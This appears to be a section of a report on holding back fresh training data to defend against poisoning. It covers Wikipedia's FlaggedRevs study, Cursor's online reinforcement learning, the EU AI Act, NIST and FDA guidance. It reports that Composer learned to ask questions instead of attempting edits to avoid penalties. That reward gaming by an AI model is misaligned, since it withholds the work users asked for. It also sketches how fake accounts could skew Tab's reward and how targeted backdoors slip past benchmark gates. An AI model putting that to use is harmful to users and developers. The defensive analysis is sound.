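Meta also tests each new model on part of the latest data, but when that data is faulty, the test examples usually have the same fault, as with the blurred images described earlier. Models may retrain every few hours, and engineers often need longer than that to find and fix a fault.

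An engineer who blocks a model's release because of faulty data should also remove the affected days from the next training run. Shankar and colleagues give the example of an app release in which sound did not work. A model retrained on that period learns from false audio data, and its predictions get worse again once the sound is back, because it has adapted to the fault.

### Wikipedia edits that wait for approval

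Some language editions of Wikipedia hold edits from people with new accounts or no account until an experienced volunteer approves them. Meanwhile, readers see the last approved version. The software, FlaggedRevs, sorts users by their record instead of looking for suspicious text, and edits from trusted users appear at once. German Wikipedia automatically trusts an account after 300 edits, at least 30 of them with a comment.

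*The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation* (Tran, Champion and colleagues, 2022) studied 17 editions for a year before and a year after each adopted the system. The editions adopted it at different times, so a single outside event is unlikely to explain a shared change. However, the study had no comparison group of editions that never adopted it.

They measured bad contributions by reversed edits, meaning edits that another user later undid. The table shows the immediate change after adoption, in standard deviations of each edition's monthly figures.

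| Who made the edits | Reversed edits that readers could see | All reversed edits | All edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| People without accounts | −1.78 | −0.54 | −0.63 |
| New accounts, first edits | −1.76 | 0.02 | About 0 |
| Returning account holders | −0.35 | −0.20 | −0.29 |
| Everyone | −1.27 | −0.40 | −0.32 |

The large falls in the first column are clear evidence that the hold kept bad edits away from readers. But it did not make people write better edits. Tran and colleagues had expected contributors to take more care once they knew somebody would check their work, yet the share of edits that other users reversed did not change significantly for any group.

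Good contributions suffered less than many Wikipedia editors had feared. People without accounts made fewer edits. The paper states that this decline is not significant after correcting for multiple tests, but its p-value of 0.003 is below the paper's own corrected threshold of 0.00625, so the decline deserves more weight than the paper gives it. Newcomers with accounts made about as many edits as before but were slightly less likely to return within 60 days. Among those whose first edit never appeared, the return rate fell by a percentage point or two from about 67%.

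Tran and colleagues estimate that the study had an 80% chance of detecting an immediate change of 0.4 standard deviations, so it may have missed smaller losses of good edits.

#### Staffing the queue

The wait for review varies widely between editions. At the time of the study, German Wikipedia had 19,994 people with review rights, and the median wait for an edit by someone without an account was two hours. Russian Wikipedia had 2,422 reviewers and a median wait of more than 13 days. An average effect across editions is therefore weak evidence of how a two-week hold affects contributors.

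Turning the system on also created a backlog, because it applied to old edits by untrusted users as well as new ones. The number of reversed edits jumped in the first month as volunteers worked through the backlog. An operator can expect something similar if a quarantine also covers existing data.

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, stopped new installations of the software in April 2017. The software had worked as a filter, but it had technical problems and took too much staff time to configure and maintain.

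#### How far the comparison goes

The same system would protect training data less well than the vandalism result suggests, because Tran and colleagues count an edit as bad only if somebody eventually reversed it. A careful poisoner would make false but plausible edits, and any that a reviewer approved and nobody later noticed would count as good contributions.

Volunteers also read every held edit and can compare it with the previous version of the article. Few training datasets can be reviewed this way. The effect on newcomers also does not carry over directly, because Wikipedia editors want to see their work appear, whereas users of a shopping site would not know that their clicks were being held.

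Wikimedia publishes records of which revisions reviewers have approved in these editions. A developer who trained only on approved versions would avoid most of the timed edits described earlier, because even a well-timed edit would have to pass review. English Wikipedia, the edition with the most text, uses a similar system only on a much smaller scale, so this approach would not protect it.

### Language models updated within hours

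The paper *Position* (2026), which argues that deployed reinforcement learning should be continual, reports that most language model providers train on fixed datasets and release new models every few months. A provider on that schedule can hold new data for several weeks with little downside, as long as the hold ends before the next training run.

Cursor is the clearest public exception. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe its autocomplete model, Tab, which handles more than 400 million requests a day and learns from whether users accept its suggestions. In a simplified version of its reward, the model receives 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and nothing for staying silent. If users accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

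0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model learns to make a suggestion only when it has at least a 25% chance of acceptance. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Together, these figures mean that users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The improvement came from leaving out unwanted ones.

The formula also shows how fake accounts could manipulate such a system. Suppose users accept a certain kind of suggestion only 10% of the time, so the model learns not to show it. If fake accounts that always accept it supplied a sixth of the responses, the apparent acceptance rate would rise to 25%. Generating a sixth of all traffic would take an enormous number of accounts, but for a rarely used programming library it might take only a few.

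#### Why holding the data breaks the method

Tab is trained with policy gradient, a method that estimates how a small change to the model would affect its reward. The estimate is valid only for suggestions that the current model made, so after each change the company has to release the new version to collect more responses. Data held until after the model changed would need a correction before the method could use them.

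Jackson and colleagues make the same point about Composer, Cursor's coding agent. They say that training on responses to older versions would be harder and would raise the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. Daily Dose of DS, a tutorial site, dates their account to March 2026.

There is also too much data for people to review. Each Composer update uses billions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. A team reviewing 80 items a day, the figure used in the malware studies, would see one in five million of Tab's requests.

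#### The gate before release

Cursor tests each new version of Composer before release, using a set of tests that includes its own benchmark, CursorBench, and releases it only if there are no significant regressions. Jackson and colleagues do not mention holding back incoming data, and the earlier account of Tab mentions neither a hold nor a test before release, though Cursor may have safeguards it has not published.

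The updates seem to help users. In a live comparison of versions of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

Such a gate works only for behaviour that the tests measure. Composer once learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Without a fix, the share of responses containing edits would have fallen sharply. Cursor noticed the change by monitoring the agent's behaviour and altered the reward. Neither this problem nor the one with the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew required users to send false data.

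Kaspersky's experiment suggests that a targeted attack would be harder to notice. A backdoor that affected one company's code would barely change a benchmark score. Cursor could compare the old and new models' output on ordinary requests without slowing the cycle much, but that check would also miss a backdoor whose trigger never appeared in those requests.

#### Other work on learning from use

Cognition, which trains coding models for the Windsurf editor, also says that production feedback directly drives its training runs. This connection is looser than Cursor's, because engineers can read feedback and change the training setup without feeding each interaction back into the model.

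Researchers are working on updates for individual users. *Sleep-Time Training* (2026) turns a day's interactions with a personal assistant into changes to its parameters while the user is away. Before training, the method reconstructs successful versions of the day's tasks and checks them in the environment where the assistant works, rather than using the raw record. The assistant kept its gains from one day to the next, but the test covered only one simulated user over four days.

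A nightly cycle suits a quarantine better than Composer's five-hour one. Checks could run between the end of the day and the update without making the user wait, and a bad update would affect one person's assistant rather than everyone's. However, this method's checks verify only that the assistant completed a task, not that the user wanted it.

### Official rules and advice

Official texts mostly call for safeguards against poisoning and leave the choice of method to the operator. Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the most direct. It covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. If such a system keeps learning after release, its developers must remove, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence its later inputs, and must address any feedback loops. Where appropriate, they must also take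 measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning.

A quarantine with good records would be one way to meet these duties, but the article does not require a quarantine or set a hold time. Ordinary spam filters and shopping recommenders generally fall outside the high-risk category. The duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, in some cases to December 2027 or later, so developers need to check which date applies to their system.

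American guidance is largely voluntary. The 2025 attack taxonomy from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) separates poisoning that damages a model's overall performance from poisoning that targets particular inputs or takes effect only when a trigger is present. NIST says that standard performance measures can usually reveal the first kind, but that targeted poisoning is much harder to defend against. Kaspersky's results closely fit this distinction.

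The 2025 guidance from the NSA and its partner agencies also recommends digital signatures for data and for every later revision. Signatures let operators check who changed a dataset and whether it has changed since a reviewer approved it. A reviewer can still approve bad data, so signatures help protect data that has passed quarantine but are a poor substitute for the quarantine itself.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a procedure closer to a gate. In 2022 Congress gave the agency the power to approve a "predetermined change control plan" for a medical device, and in December 2024 the FDA published final guidance on these plans for AI devices. The manufacturer describes in advance which changes it intends to make, how it will collect data and retrain and test the model, and what risks the changes bring. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes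 without a new application for each. Significant changes outside the plan may still need a new application.

Such a plan sets the release rule before anyone knows what the new data will look like, so engineers do not have to invent one under pressure. Suppose a company's plan lets it retrain a scan-reading model on images from new hospitals, as long as accuracy stays above a stated level for every patient group. If a new scanner changes the images, the engineers hold the update until it passes the agreed tests and keep using the authorised version in the meantime.
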